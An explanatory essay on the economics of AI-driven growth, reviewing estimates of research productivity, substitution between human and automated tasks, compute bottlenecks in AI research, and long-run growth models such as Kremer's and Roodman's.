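For the whole economy, r can also be estimated by dividing average growth by the growth rate of research effort. Research effort rose 23-fold over about eight decades, or 4% a year, and growth averaged 1.7%, which makes r a little over 0.4 instead of 0.32. The two methods give the same r on a balanced growth path, but US growth drifted down during these decades, and Bloom and colleagues' method counts the slowdown as a further fall in research productivity. This is also why multiplying 0.32 by 4% gives only 1.3%,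 less than the average growth of the period.

Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, attributes the fame of Bloom and colleagues' study to the variety of fields in which research effort keeps rising. But Bloom and colleagues could only include fields where they could match research to results. They left out the falling price of light because electric generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and they did not know which research to count, according to their explanation quoted in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The remaining cases are technologies with a clear measure of progress and an identifiable group of researchers. This sample is likely to miss research that opens up new fields, where ideas may be easier to find.

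The figure for the whole economy covers new fields too, but nobody can count TFP directly, as engineers can count transistors. If some of its growth came from moving workers and capital to better uses, ideas contributed less than the total. If a fifth of the growth came from such moves, r would fall from 0.32 to about 0.26. Estimates for other countries can differ far more. Erdil and colleagues compare two for China between 1978 and 2004. In one, which uses official output figures, TFP grows by 3.6% a year, while in the other it hardly grows at all. Depending on which estimate they used, an economist could conclude that Chinese research was productive or that it achieved almost nothing.

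### What smooth growth cannot reveal

The growth equation has three unknowns (λ, β and the constant). Each pair of observations of technology gives one equation, so Erdil and colleagues calculate that an economist needs at least four observations, and more if the data contain random noise. But when research and technology both grow at constant rates, extra observations can't separate λ from β, because they only give the same ratio of the two again.

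A sudden change in research effort would make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. If TFP is growing by 1.3% a year when research input jumps tenfold and stays there, then with λ at 1 and β at 3.1, growth rises to 13% but halves within two and a half years. With both exponents half as large, growth rises only to 4.1% and takes about 16 years to halve. r is the same in both cases, but a few years of data would distinguish them. The US series contains no such jump, since even the 23-fold rise was spread over eight decades.

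In 2019 Michael Peters fitted a growth model to a sudden change in population, caused by the expulsions that forced millions of people to resettle in Germany after the Second World War. Ekerdt and Wu report his estimate as equivalent to a β of 0.12, which would make r about 8 if λ is 1. At the other extreme, a 2002 paper by Jones considered values of β as high as 20, which would make r 0.05. An advantage of Peters's estimate is that war, not the state of technology, decided who moved. But the expulsions changed the number of customers and workers in a region as well as the number of researchers, so the estimate depends heavily on how the model connects population to ideas.

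If λ were zero, technology would advance at the same rate however much research was done. Erdil and colleagues think a measure of research input should be used for forecasts only if it can rule this out, and they find that often no available measure can. The data vary too little to show the effect of research, which doesn't mean that research is useless. But this does weaken estimates of r made by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research. If a technology improves by 30% a year while research grows by 20%, the division gives an r of 1.5, even if the additional research contributed nothing.

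Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1, which attributes all of the difficulty of finding new ideas to β. Studies that estimate the exponents separately divide it between λ and β. Erdil and colleagues cite two reviews that combine many such estimates. The first, by Neves and Sequeira in 2018, found that a larger stock of ideas reduces the returns to research only weakly. Their 2020 review found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. Together, the reviews suggest that λ is well below 1 and β is well below 3. That could leave r close to its usual value, but progress would respond much more slowly to a sudden expansion of research.

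### Estimates for chess programs and other software

Software is easier to study than a whole economy because it improves quickly and developers keep every version. Erdil and colleagues studied how Stockfish, an open-source chess program, improved between 2013 and 2024. They measured its efficiency by how much less computation a newer version needs to play as well as an older one. Progress was mostly gradual until 2020, when the developers added a neural network and efficiency jumped.

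Such a jump can distort estimates from a method that assumes smooth progress, so Erdil and colleagues let each unit of research produce a random amount of progress, occasionally a very large one. They chose the exponents that made the observed history most probable. For chess, they estimated r at about 0.83. The ranges of plausible values were wide for computer vision and several other kinds of software.

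In one version of the model, each unit of research has its own luck. In another, everyone working at the same time shares the same luck, as they might if a single discovery suddenly helped them all. The two versions are identical without luck, but with real data they give substantially different values of λ, β and r.

The estimate of r also depends on who counts as a researcher. For chess, a narrow definition could include only people who work on a leading engine, while a broad one could include anyone who works on game-playing programs. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that efficiency rises tenfold while the narrow group grows from 5 people to 50 and the broad group from 500 to 1,000. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of researchers gives an r of 1 with the narrow definition and 3.3 with the broad one. Erdil and colleagues warn that the narrow count often grows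 much faster in a new field because it starts from so few people.

Leaving out computing power can bias the estimate of r, just as leaving out laboratory equipment can, because developers use computing to test their ideas. Suppose that efficiency improves by 25% a year, the number of researchers grows by 20% and computing for experiments grows by 60%. Counting only people gives an r of 1.25. If people and computing contribute equally, research input grows by about 40% a year and r is about 0.6.

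Efficiency is hard to measure in machine learning. Researchers can track how much computing a model needs to reach a given score on a fixed test, but progress on a narrow test may be faster than progress in general. They can also fit a formula that predicts performance from the resources used, but this combines many improvements into a single number. Some improvements save a larger share of computing in big systems than in small ones, so no single number is right for both.

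The growth model *GATE* sets r for software at 1.25, citing Erdil and colleagues' results across several fields. It assumes a λ of 0.4, which makes β 0.32, and allows for about a tenfold range of uncertainty in β. If that range is centred on 0.32 and λ stays at 0.4, r could be anywhere from 0.4 to 4. Davidson and colleagues use an r of 1. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether r is above or below 1, even for research done by people.

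### Whether researchers became less able

Ekerdt and Wu think every estimate so far is wrong to treat one researcher, or one researcher's wage, as the same amount of research in every decade. The number of US researchers rose about sixfold between 1960 and 2017, and their share of the labour force rose from 0.6% to 1.4%. If the most able people were already in research, those who joined later would have been less able on average. Research input would then have grown more slowly than the headcount, and ideas would not have become as hard to find as the headcount implies.

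Dividing research spending by the average wage does not correct for a fall in researchers' average ability. Suppose that 100 researchers earn $100,000 each, and that the profession then grows to 600 people with half the average ability. If pay follows ability, the average wage falls to $50,000 and total spending is $30 million. Dividing spending by the average wage gives 600 researchers, although they do only as much research as 300 people of the original average ability. The right divisor would be the price of a fixed amount of ability, but an economist can't work that out from average wages without already knowing how ability has changed.

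Ekerdt and Wu inferred ability from earnings. They used the National Survey of College Graduates, which asks people what they mainly do at work, to estimate how many members of each scientific, engineering or related occupation do research. They then applied those shares to census data going back to 1960. Two patterns in the earnings suggested that newcomers were less able:

- Researchers who later left research earned about 8% less than those who stayed, while other graduates who moved into research earned about 20% more than those who did not. If people who switch are the ones who were nearly indifferent between the two kinds of work, the least committed researchers are less able than the average researcher.
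- Earnings among graduates became more unequal as more people went to college, as one would expect if the new graduates were less able than the earlier ones.

Ekerdt and Wu fitted a model to these patterns in which people decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research. In the model, researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. Nearly all of the fall came from the expansion of college education, which raised graduates from 10% to 37% of the labour force. Researchers became a smaller share of graduates, which offset a little of the fall.

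Ekerdt and Wu assume that the number of researchers grew by 2.6% a year and TFP by 1.5%, and find that correcting for ability lowers β from 1.72 to 0.93. With λ at 1, this raises r from 0.58 to 1.08. But a sixfold rise in the number of researchers over 57 years is 3.1% a year, not 2.6%, and at the faster rate the correction raises r by less. It also raises r by less when applied to Bloom and colleagues' estimate, as the last row of the table shows. That row assumes that ability fell by 1.2% a year throughout the period they study, the rate implied by a 49% fall between 1960 and 2017.

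| Starting point (λ = 1) | β before and after correction | r before and after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ekerdt and Wu, researchers growing 2.6% a year | 1.7 → 0.9 | 0.58 → 1.08 |
| The same, with researchers growing 3.1% a year | 2.1 → 1.3 | 0.48 → 0.76 |
| Bloom and colleagues | 3.1 → 2.4 | 0.32 → 0.41 |

Falling ability is different from a λ below 1. A low λ reduces the return whenever the number of researchers grows, even if they are all equally able. The effect that Ekerdt and Wu describe depends on researchers' share of the labour force, so it stops when that share stops rising. It should also be absent when the new researchers are copies of one AI model, because the copies are all equally able. The corrected value of r is therefore the better guide for AI. The correction means that economists have overestimated β for both people and AI, not that AI faces a lower β than people do.

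### How strong the evidence for falling ability is

The 49% figure is right only if the changing mix of people caused the whole increase in earnings inequality among graduates. If computers or global markets also raised the pay of the most successful graduates, the model overstates the fall in ability. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge this assumption and compare their results with an earlier, independent study by Carneiro and Lee. Ekerdt and Wu's model implies that graduates' pay advantage would have been about 32% higher if their average ability had not fallen between 1960 and 2000, while Carneiro and Lee found 30%.

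The model also holds the distribution of ability in the population fixed. It measures how far down that distribution employers have had to hire, and leaves out anything that made people of a given rank better researchers, such as better schools or graduate training. If training improved, ability actually fell by less than 49%.

In a July 2026 appendix to *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, Ekerdt and Wu extended the estimate to 2021, and it rose slightly, to 52.6%. Adjusting earnings for gender and race hardly changed it. Earnings inequality also grew among researchers under 35, so older researchers' rewards for past discoveries can't fully explain the increase. Allowing for immigration changed the estimate more. In a version that starts in 1970, the fall is 38% if immigrants and people born in the US have the same average ability, and 32% if differences in ability explain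 the gaps between the two groups. Ekerdt and Wu regard the second case as an extreme, because it would place the average immigrant at about the 95th percentile of US-born workers in research ability.

The appendix also contains evidence that doesn't depend on the model. Scientists and engineers in a survey that began in 1997 had lower and more widely spread scores on a standard aptitude test than those in a similar survey from 1979, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Ekerdt and Wu found a similar decline in how often later patents cited inventors' early work. Inventors who first patented in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who first patented in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year each patent was granted.

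If ideas had become harder to find for everybody, old and new inventors would have been affected equally in any given year, and that adjustment would have removed the effect from the patent evidence. The remaining difference should come from the inventors or from the kind of work they chose, and comparing inventors within the same technical field hardly reduced it. It need not come from ability, though. In any given year, newer inventors have had less practice, and Ekerdt and Wu accept that the burden of knowledge could also explain part of the gap. Lower ability and the burden of knowledge are both human limits, but they would affect AI differently. An AI model can avoid much of the burden of knowledge, whereas lower ability among recent researchers only means that past research input was smaller than it looked.

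### Spillovers and double counting

Research in one field often helps another, and this can distort r in either direction. Chip research, for example, makes it cheaper to search for drugs, but transistor density doesn't measure that benefit, so the measured return understates the return to the economy as a whole. In a field that receives such help, the measured return overstates what the field's own research achieved, because part of the progress came from research that isn't counted among its inputs.

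Suppose that research and technology both grow by 4% a year in each of two fields, so that r appears to be 1 in both. Each field really has a β of 1.5, but a 1% advance in one raises research productivity in the other by 0.5%. If AI expands research in both fields equally, advances in each continue to raise productivity in the other, and 1 is the right value. If AI expands research in only one, the other field falls behind and the long-run return in the first is closer to 1/1.5, or 0.67. The measured value therefore comes from a period when the two fields grew together. AI may not expand them equally, since some research is harder to automate, as drug trials are compared with programming.

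Aggregate TFP already includes the benefits of better chips and software. A model that gives hardware and software their own returns and then uses 0.32 for all other research, as Davidson and colleagues do, may therefore count some progress twice. If computing supplied 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual TFP growth, other research would account for only 1 point, and r for that research would be 0.25 if its input also grew by 4% a year. But total research input includes research on chips and software. If that research grew faster than the rest, the remaining input grew by less than 4% a year, and r would be higher than 0.25. The error from double counting is probably small compared with the uncertainty about researchers' ability.

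### An observation that would separate the two readings

AIs doing research will find progress harder as a technology advances, whether returns belong to ideas or to people, but how much harder depends on which is true. Suppose that people improving a piece of software face a β of 1. After a tenfold improvement, each of them makes progress at a tenth of the original rate. If β belongs entirely to the ideas, AI slows by the same proportion. If a third of β comes from human limits that AI lacks, AI faces a β of 0.67 and still progresses at 21% of its original rate.

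It is therefore more important to measure how quickly AI's research productivity declines than how high it starts. Software is the best place to measure this because its efficiency grows much faster than total factor productivity (TFP). TFP growing at 1.3% a year would take about 177 years to rise tenfold, while software efficiency growing at 70% a year, the initial rate in *GATE*, would take about four.

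Researchers would have to measure the AI's effort independently, for example by how long people would take to do the same work, and record how much computing it used for experiments. Otherwise, they could mistake a growing supply of computers for a lower β.

Researchers might not have to wait four years. They could give an AI system an old version of a program such as Stockfish, measure how much it improves the program with a fixed amount of effort, and repeat the test with more recent versions. If the AI's progress falls from one version to the next as steeply as the human developers' did, the difficulty lies in the ideas. The main obstacle is that the AI may have learned the later improvements during training, which would inflate its progress on old versions and make the decline look too steep. To avoid this, researchers would need programs whose later versions had never been public.

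Ekerdt and Wu's explanation can be tested without AI. If falling ability accounts for much of the decline in research productivity, the decline should slow wherever researchers stop becoming a larger share of the workforce, even if their number keeps growing with the population.

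## Whether the tasks left to people will hold back the rest

Even if the returns to research are high, people may still have to do part of the work. How much that limits growth depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is below 1, the tasks left to people put an upper limit on output, and output can keep growing only as fast as that limit rises.

### Why estimates for capital and labour overstate σ

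Economists usually infer σ from the elasticity between capital and labour, a related number they have studied for decades. It measures how far firms shift from workers to machines when wages rise relative to the cost of machines. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5% more capital per worker.

Jones and Tonetti cite three recent estimates, all below 1. Gechert and colleagues (2022) argued for an average of 0.3, based on a meta-analysis. Young (2025) fitted a production function that includes capital, labour, and the materials and services firms buy from each other, and found 0.4 to 0.5. Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimated 0.5 to 0.7.

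These figures are upper bounds on σ because firms can respond to higher wages in two ways. They can use more machinery on the tasks that machines already do, and they can give machines tasks that people used to do. Only the first response reflects σ. Suppose that σ is 0.3, machines do half of all tasks and relative wages rise by 10%. If firms don't reassign any tasks, capital per worker rises by about 3%. If they also raise the automated share f from 50% to 50.7%, capital per worker rises by about 6%, and an economist would estimate an elasticity of 0.6 from the data.

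The measured elasticity is therefore a reduced-form number that depends on how long firms have to reorganise and how many tasks are close to the point where a machine costs the same as a worker. If AI brought many tasks to that point at once, a small rise in wages could move a lot of work to machines. The measured elasticity might then exceed 1 even though σ had not changed.

Forecasters have not always allowed for this difference. Models of AI-driven growth typically set σ between 0.5 and 0.67, based on aggregate estimates for capital and labour (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). GATE uses 0.61. If Jones and Tonetti are right, the best guess in these models is close to the highest plausible value. Jones and Tonetti's own value of 0.3 equals the average in the meta-analysis, so by the same argument it could also be too high.

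### Computers improved and earned less

Jones and Tonetti also draw on the history of computers. The share of US business income that goes to computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the internet boom of the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. Meanwhile, computing power grew rapidly, and a chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. We should expect the share to fall as computing power grows if σ is below 1.

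But the fall in computers' share of income from 4.3% to 3.0% is far too small for a σ of 0.3 if computers did the same tasks throughout. If computing power grew a thousandfold relative to output after 2000, a σ of 0.3 with the same tasks would have cut that share to about a ten-millionth of its old level. Under the same assumptions, the actual fall would require a σ of about 0.95. So either σ is much higher than Jones and Tonetti assume, or firms kept finding new tasks for computers. The second explanation fits their model.

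Computers' share still fell, whereas the share of capital as a whole has risen since 1950. AI could follow either pattern. An AI system that only got better and cheaper at writing code would probably earn a shrinking share of income, as computers did. One that kept moving into work that now needs people could earn a growing share. It would not have to do that work the way people do, because a task can be essential even if the human way of doing it is not. Jones and Tonetti point out that farmers have always had to till the soil, but did it first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor guided by satellite.

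### How fast automation has to go

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues set σ at 1 for their main thresholds, but they argue that growth can still explode at a lower σ if automation is fast enough. For each 1% rise in AI labour per person, the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks must fall by at least (1−σ)%.

As with machines in Jones and Tonetti's model, when σ is below 1, more AI labour reduces AI's share of the total bill for labour, while automating more tasks increases it. If automation proceeds at the required speed, the two effects cancel out. People also concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so in the long run total labour input grows as fast as AI labour, as it would under full automation. Whether growth explodes then depends on the returns to research and investment.

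The table shows what this requires if AI labour per person doubles every year and AI starts with half of all tasks.

| Years | AI labour per person | Automated share needed, σ = 0.3 | Automated share needed, σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 62% | 57% |
| 5 | 32 | 92% | 79% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.2% | 94% |

With σ at 0.3, AI would have to take over almost a quarter of the remaining human tasks in the first year, and the required rate then rises towards 38% a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in the past machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year in private business and 4.2% in the computer industry. At 1.7% a year and today's automated share of 81%, the condition holds only if machine labour per person grows by no more than about 3% a year.

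If any task always needs people, the condition eventually fails, because the ratio of unautomated to automated tasks can then never reach zero. If 5% of tasks always needed people, the example with σ at 0.3 would reach this limit after about six years.

Output could still rise a long way. If AI were unlimited on the other 95% of tasks and everyone moved to the last 5%, total labour input could rise about 72-fold. That would be enough for about 16 years of growth at 30% a year, provided that people were equally good at the remaining work and investment kept up. A permanent human task therefore rules out a singularity but still allows a long period of explosive growth.

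Jones and Tonetti have a related rule for the case where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In approximate form, growth explodes if

workers' improvement + (automation rate)/(1−σ) > growth of output

where the automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. With workers improving by 0.5% a year and σ at 0.3, the left side is 2.9% in the version fitted to private business. Output grows by 3%, so the economy just misses an explosion. It settles instead at a growth rate of about 19% a year, which it approaches extremely slowly. In the version fitted to computers the left side is 6.2%, about twice what an explosion needs.

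If σ were 0.33 instead of 0.3, the private business version would cross the threshold too. But σ is far too uncertain to distinguish those two values, and growth would look much the same for decades just above or just below the threshold. The automation rate matters more for a forecast of this century, because faster automation would bring the acceleration forward.

### Epoch AI's argument that bottlenecks are overrated

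Economists often call the drag on growth from slowly improving work the Baumol effect. As other things get cheaper, work that has not become more productive takes up a growing share of costs. Potlogea and Ho argue that sceptics of explosive growth overrate this effect. Growth in GATE took off despite a σ below 1 and the obstacles they added, and it usually did so even at much lower values of σ. They suspect that anyone who keeps adding bottlenecks until growth looks normal is forcing the model to give the desired answer.

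Their argument can be tested by putting Jones and Tonetti's σ in place of GATE's. Suppose that AI is unlimited on a share f of tasks and that people spread themselves evenly over the others. The ceiling on total labour input, as a multiple of what people could supply without AI, is then

ceiling = (1/(1−f))^(1/(1−σ))

| Automated share | Ceiling at σ = 0.3 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.7 | 2.5 |
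| 50% | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 27 | 370 |

If AI went from no tasks to 30% of them in three years, the ceiling would rise by 36% a year with GATE's σ and by 18% a year with Jones and Tonetti's σ of 0.3. Even 18% would be extraordinary. But if AI took over tasks at the historical rate for private business, reaching 30% would take about 21 years, and with σ still at 0.3 the ceiling would rise by only 2.4% a year. The slower automation therefore reduces the ceiling's growth by a factor of more than seven, compared with a factor of two for the lower σ.

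Potlogea and Ho are therefore right that a σ below 1 does not by itself prevent explosive growth. Their results are much weaker evidence that bottlenecks matter little, because GATE leaves out several things that could slow automation. It has no robots, which physical tasks would require, and no delay while firms adopt new technology. It counts a task as automated once AI can do it, even if no one uses AI for it. Its early surge also depends on far more investment than AI now attracts. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge these gaps but point out that GATE also holds TFP constant, which lowers its growth estimates.

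### The pace of automation in AI research

Automation could plausibly go fastest in AI research. Tadepalli studies whether this research could sustain an explosion driven by software alone, with the number of researchers and chips fixed. The standard growth equation adds up research effort as if only the total mattered. It implies that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks with σ below 1.

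Software progress then has to do two things. It must make AI more efficient, so that the same chips supply more research labour, and it must extend AI to more tasks. Efficiency alone leaves people as the bottleneck. New tasks alone spread a fixed amount of AI labour ever more thinly. For an explosion, both of these ratios must exceed 1:

- growth of efficiency divided by growth of research input, which is r for software;
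- the rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks, divided by (1−σ) times the growth of research input.

When r is above 1, the second requirement is looser than Davidson and colleagues' condition. It allows AI labour to grow somewhat faster than automation can keep up with, as long as the ceiling rises fast enough to offset ideas getting harder to find.

Nobody has published a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates automation indirectly, using METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer, and uses the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks to estimate how much work lies beyond any given horizon. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining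 human work. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software.

The first ratio comes to 1.07 and the second to 3.45. Tadepalli takes a high value of σ from GATE, but the second ratio stays above 1 at lower values. It is about 1.9 with σ at 0.3, and about 1.35 with σ at zero, where tasks cannot replace each other at all. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs across their plausible ranges, the second ratio exceeds 1 in 85% of simulations and both ratios do in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Uncertainty about σ contributes about 2% of the uncertainty in the outcome, compared with 45% for the rate of efficiency progress.

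σ seems almost unimportant in these results only because the assumed pace of automation is so high. Software progress alone would automate about 69% of the remaining human research work each year, compared with 4.2% a year historically in the computer industry. Including growth in computing power raises the figure to 92%, which would leave less than 1% of the work that now needs people after two years.

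That seems too fast. METR chose its tasks to test AI systems, so they don't necessarily resemble a laboratory's work. That work may include more long projects and more tasks that are hard for reasons other than length. If σ is 0.3 and we take the low end of Tadepalli's range for how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer, the second ratio falls to about 0.8 and people become the bottleneck again.

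AI may also speed up only part of the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes how this could produce a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps, each using half the computing power, and AI can improve the software for only one of them. If it makes that step 100 times as efficient, the whole process becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress might accelerate for a while and then stall, so a brief acceleration would not show that an explosion had begun.

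### Whether computing power can replace researchers, or the reverse

Tadepalli leaves out experiments. In AI research these mostly consist of training models, so the equipment that could run short is computing power.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity between computing power and researchers. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. A laboratory that minimizes its costs will use more computing per employee as computing becomes cheaper relative to wages, and the size of that response gives the elasticity.

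They estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers in two ways. When they counted raw computing power, the elasticity was 2.58, which would make the two easy to substitute for each other. When they counted the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at nearly the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

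An invented example shows how the same data can give opposite answers. Suppose computing becomes four times cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories use 32 times as much of it per researcher. Use has risen much more than the price has fallen, which implies an elasticity of 2.5. But suppose the largest models have also become 32 times as big. A full-size experiment then costs eight times as much relative to wages, yet each researcher still runs the same number, which implies an elasticity of zero.

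The choice between the two depends on whether a small experiment can show what will work in a large model. If it can, raw computing power is the better measure, and software progress alone could explode once AI could fully replace researchers, if r was above 1. If experiments must be near full size to be informative, software progress could explode only if β were negative, meaning that ideas became easier to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β implausible, because progress would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

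The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu pieced together some wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their headcounts include staff who do no research. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is not clearly different from 1. The second estimate stayed close to zero or below it in all their checks.

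That consistency may come from an assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing in every firm and every year. This fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio may also be far off, since *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error of the same factor every year would not affect the estimates, because they depend on changes over time, but both could be wrong if the true ratio changed.

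An elasticity of 1 lies between the two extremes, and means that a shortage of computing slows research without stopping it. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption in an extension of its main model. In the extension, halving the growth of computing power would cut the growth of AI time horizons by about 45%, compared with 50% in the main model, where computing for experiments is the only input to research. Adding researchers to the model therefore makes little difference, even when they can partly replace computing.

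AI might find ways around a shortage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists better extrapolation from small experiments, software that makes experiments cheaper, methods that need less computing, and improvements that need no experiments at all. Whitfill and Wu would dispute the second, because more efficient software also lets a laboratory train a more capable model with the same chips. If experiments have to grow along with the model, the laboratory can't run any more of them than before.

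Extrapolating from smaller experiments looks more promising. If researchers can learn as much from a model a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments. But that is a one-time gain, so to sustain an explosion, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from smaller experiments.

Whitfill and Wu plan to estimate the elasticity with randomised trials, which would avoid much of the guesswork about past prices and budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that researchers may need to know only how much research output currently responds to better AI, rather than the whole relationship between people, AI and computing. That response could weaken as computing becomes scarcer relative to AI labour, so a laboratory would have to repeat the measurement as automation advances.

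## Which stretch of history the models should be fitted to

Most of the estimates so far, including the usual r of about one third, use United States data that starts in the 1930s or later. Economists who instead fit a growth equation to the last 12,000 years get a forecast of explosive growth within decades, without assuming anything about AI.

### The steady record

In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed some regularities that he thought any theory of growth should explain. Output per worker grows at a steady rate, capital grows about as fast as output, and labour and capital each receive a roughly constant share of income. US output per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, and Jones finds that changes in the ratio of capital to output have contributed essentially nothing to this growth since 1950. The income shares have been less steady, with capital's share rising in Jones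 and Tonetti's data for private business.

Economists built their standard models to reproduce Kaldor's facts. Fixed exponents on capital and labour keep their income shares constant as the economy grows, and a balanced growth path keeps growth steady. Such a model predicts acceleration only if someone changes its inputs or parameters. Davidson calls forecasts that extend the steady record the "standard story", with output per person in the richest countries growing at about 2% a year until 2100 and world output growing slightly faster.

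### The accelerating record

Over longer periods, by contrast, growth in world output has accelerated. In the data Davidson uses, it first passed 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.3% to 3% took less than a tenth as long as the rise from 0.03% to 0.3%. Growth then peaked at about 5% in the 1960s, but it would have reached 30% in the 1950s if the next tenfold rise had again been ten times faster.

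Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, offered an explanation for the acceleration. In his simplest model, each person is equally likely to invent something, so technology grows at a rate proportional to population. Better technology produces more food, and population grows until income per person is back at its old level. Population therefore keeps pace with technology, and

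growth of population = constant × population

If this is right, growth divided by population should be the same at every date. The table works out that ratio from Kremer's figures.

| Year | Population, millions | Growth until the next date in the data, % a year | Growth per billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 BCE | 50 | 0.14 | 2.8 |
| 1 CE | 170 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 1800 | 900 | 0.58 | 0.6 |
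| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83 | 0.5 |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8 | 0.4 |

The ratio is fairly stable from 1700 to 1960, but not before or after. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another. Those with larger initial populations went on to have faster technological progress and population growth, which supports the link from people to ideas without relying on the world totals.

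In an equation like Kremer's, population becomes infinite on a specific date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such an equation to 2,000 years of data and, evidently as a joke, gave the date as Friday 13 November 2026.

Hanson (2000) fitted a series of separate growth modes to output instead of population. His equation adds several terms, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A term that starts small but grows fast eventually overtakes the others. For example, a term that doubles every 15 years takes about 150 years to overtake one that starts a thousand times larger but doubles every 1,000 years. The terms let the curve follow the successive periods of growth that came with toolmaking, farming and industry. Hanson then projected the next mode from the pattern of past ones, which includes very few transitions, and suggested that its doubling time would be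 measured in days.

David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, returned to a single smooth equation but added chance. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, used estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In simplified form, his equation is

growth of Y = s × Y^B + δ + random shocks

where Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people invest and how productive the investment is, and δ is a small correction for things that wear out or get lost. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. At zero, growth would be constant on average. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%.

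Infinite output remained almost certain in Roodman's model even with random shocks, which he had hoped would make it only a possibility. When the fitted model starts from 2019, the chance of avoiding an explosion is about 1 in 10^69, and the median date is 2047, give or take 16 years. When it starts from 10,000 BCE, the median date is 1527, so in half of the model's alternative histories the explosion comes before the industrial revolution. Roodman does not expect infinite output, but he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable. In another of his simulations, where growth uses up natural resources, output explodes and then collapses.

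### When more output stopped producing more people

The relationship in Kremer's simple model has already failed once. An economist who fitted it to the world population of 1960 and its growth over the following decade would have predicted 7.6 billion people in 1990 and an infinite number by about 2010. The actual figure for 1990 was 5.3 billion. World population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1968, and by 2020 it was about half that.

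It failed because the demographic transition, the change from large families to small ones, ended the feedback from output to population. Roodman cites the economist Oded Galor's explanation that new technology raised the demand for skills, so parents had fewer children and spent more on educating each. The old relationship between output and population was therefore reduced-form. It depended on how families behaved at low incomes, and nobody could have learned from medieval data how they would behave at high ones. Kremer extended his model so that population growth falls once income is high enough, and the extended version is consistent with both periods.

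The change did not show up in world totals for decades. Davidson dates it to about 1880 in the leading economies, but falling death rates elsewhere kept world population growth rising until the 1960s. Kremer's equation would therefore still have fit world data in 1950, 70 years after it had stopped describing the richest countries.

Davidson's argument that AI would restore the loop depends on only one link having broken. Higher output stopped leading to more people, but more researchers could still produce more ideas, so AI would have to replace only the link from output to people.

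Roodman's theoretical work supports this up to a point. He studied a model in which people reinvest output in every input, including population and technology. With his illustrative values, doubling every input except technology raises output a little less than twofold, and growth can still accelerate as long as β is below 10. Applying Bloom and colleagues' data to this model, he gets a β of 4. Ideas could therefore be getting harder to find at the measured rate without preventing an explosion, provided that output feeds back into all the other inputs. (This is Erdil and Besiroglu's condition, r + b > 1, with b at 0.9.)

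The ancient record may even be compatible with the modern value of β. In a more general version of Kremer's model, where ideas can get harder to find, population growth is proportional to population raised to the power

1 − (land's share of income × β)

Land matters because more people have to share the same fields. Until recently, output grew almost entirely because population did, so Roodman's 0.55 can serve as an estimate of this power. A β of 3 then fits if land's share is 15%. Kremer thought a third was a generous estimate of that share, and he also considered a tenth. But Roodman reports that Kremer's method puts the power at 1.22, which would mean that ideas were getting easier to find. The long record is therefore too imprecise to show whether the idea production function stayed the same when the link to population broke.

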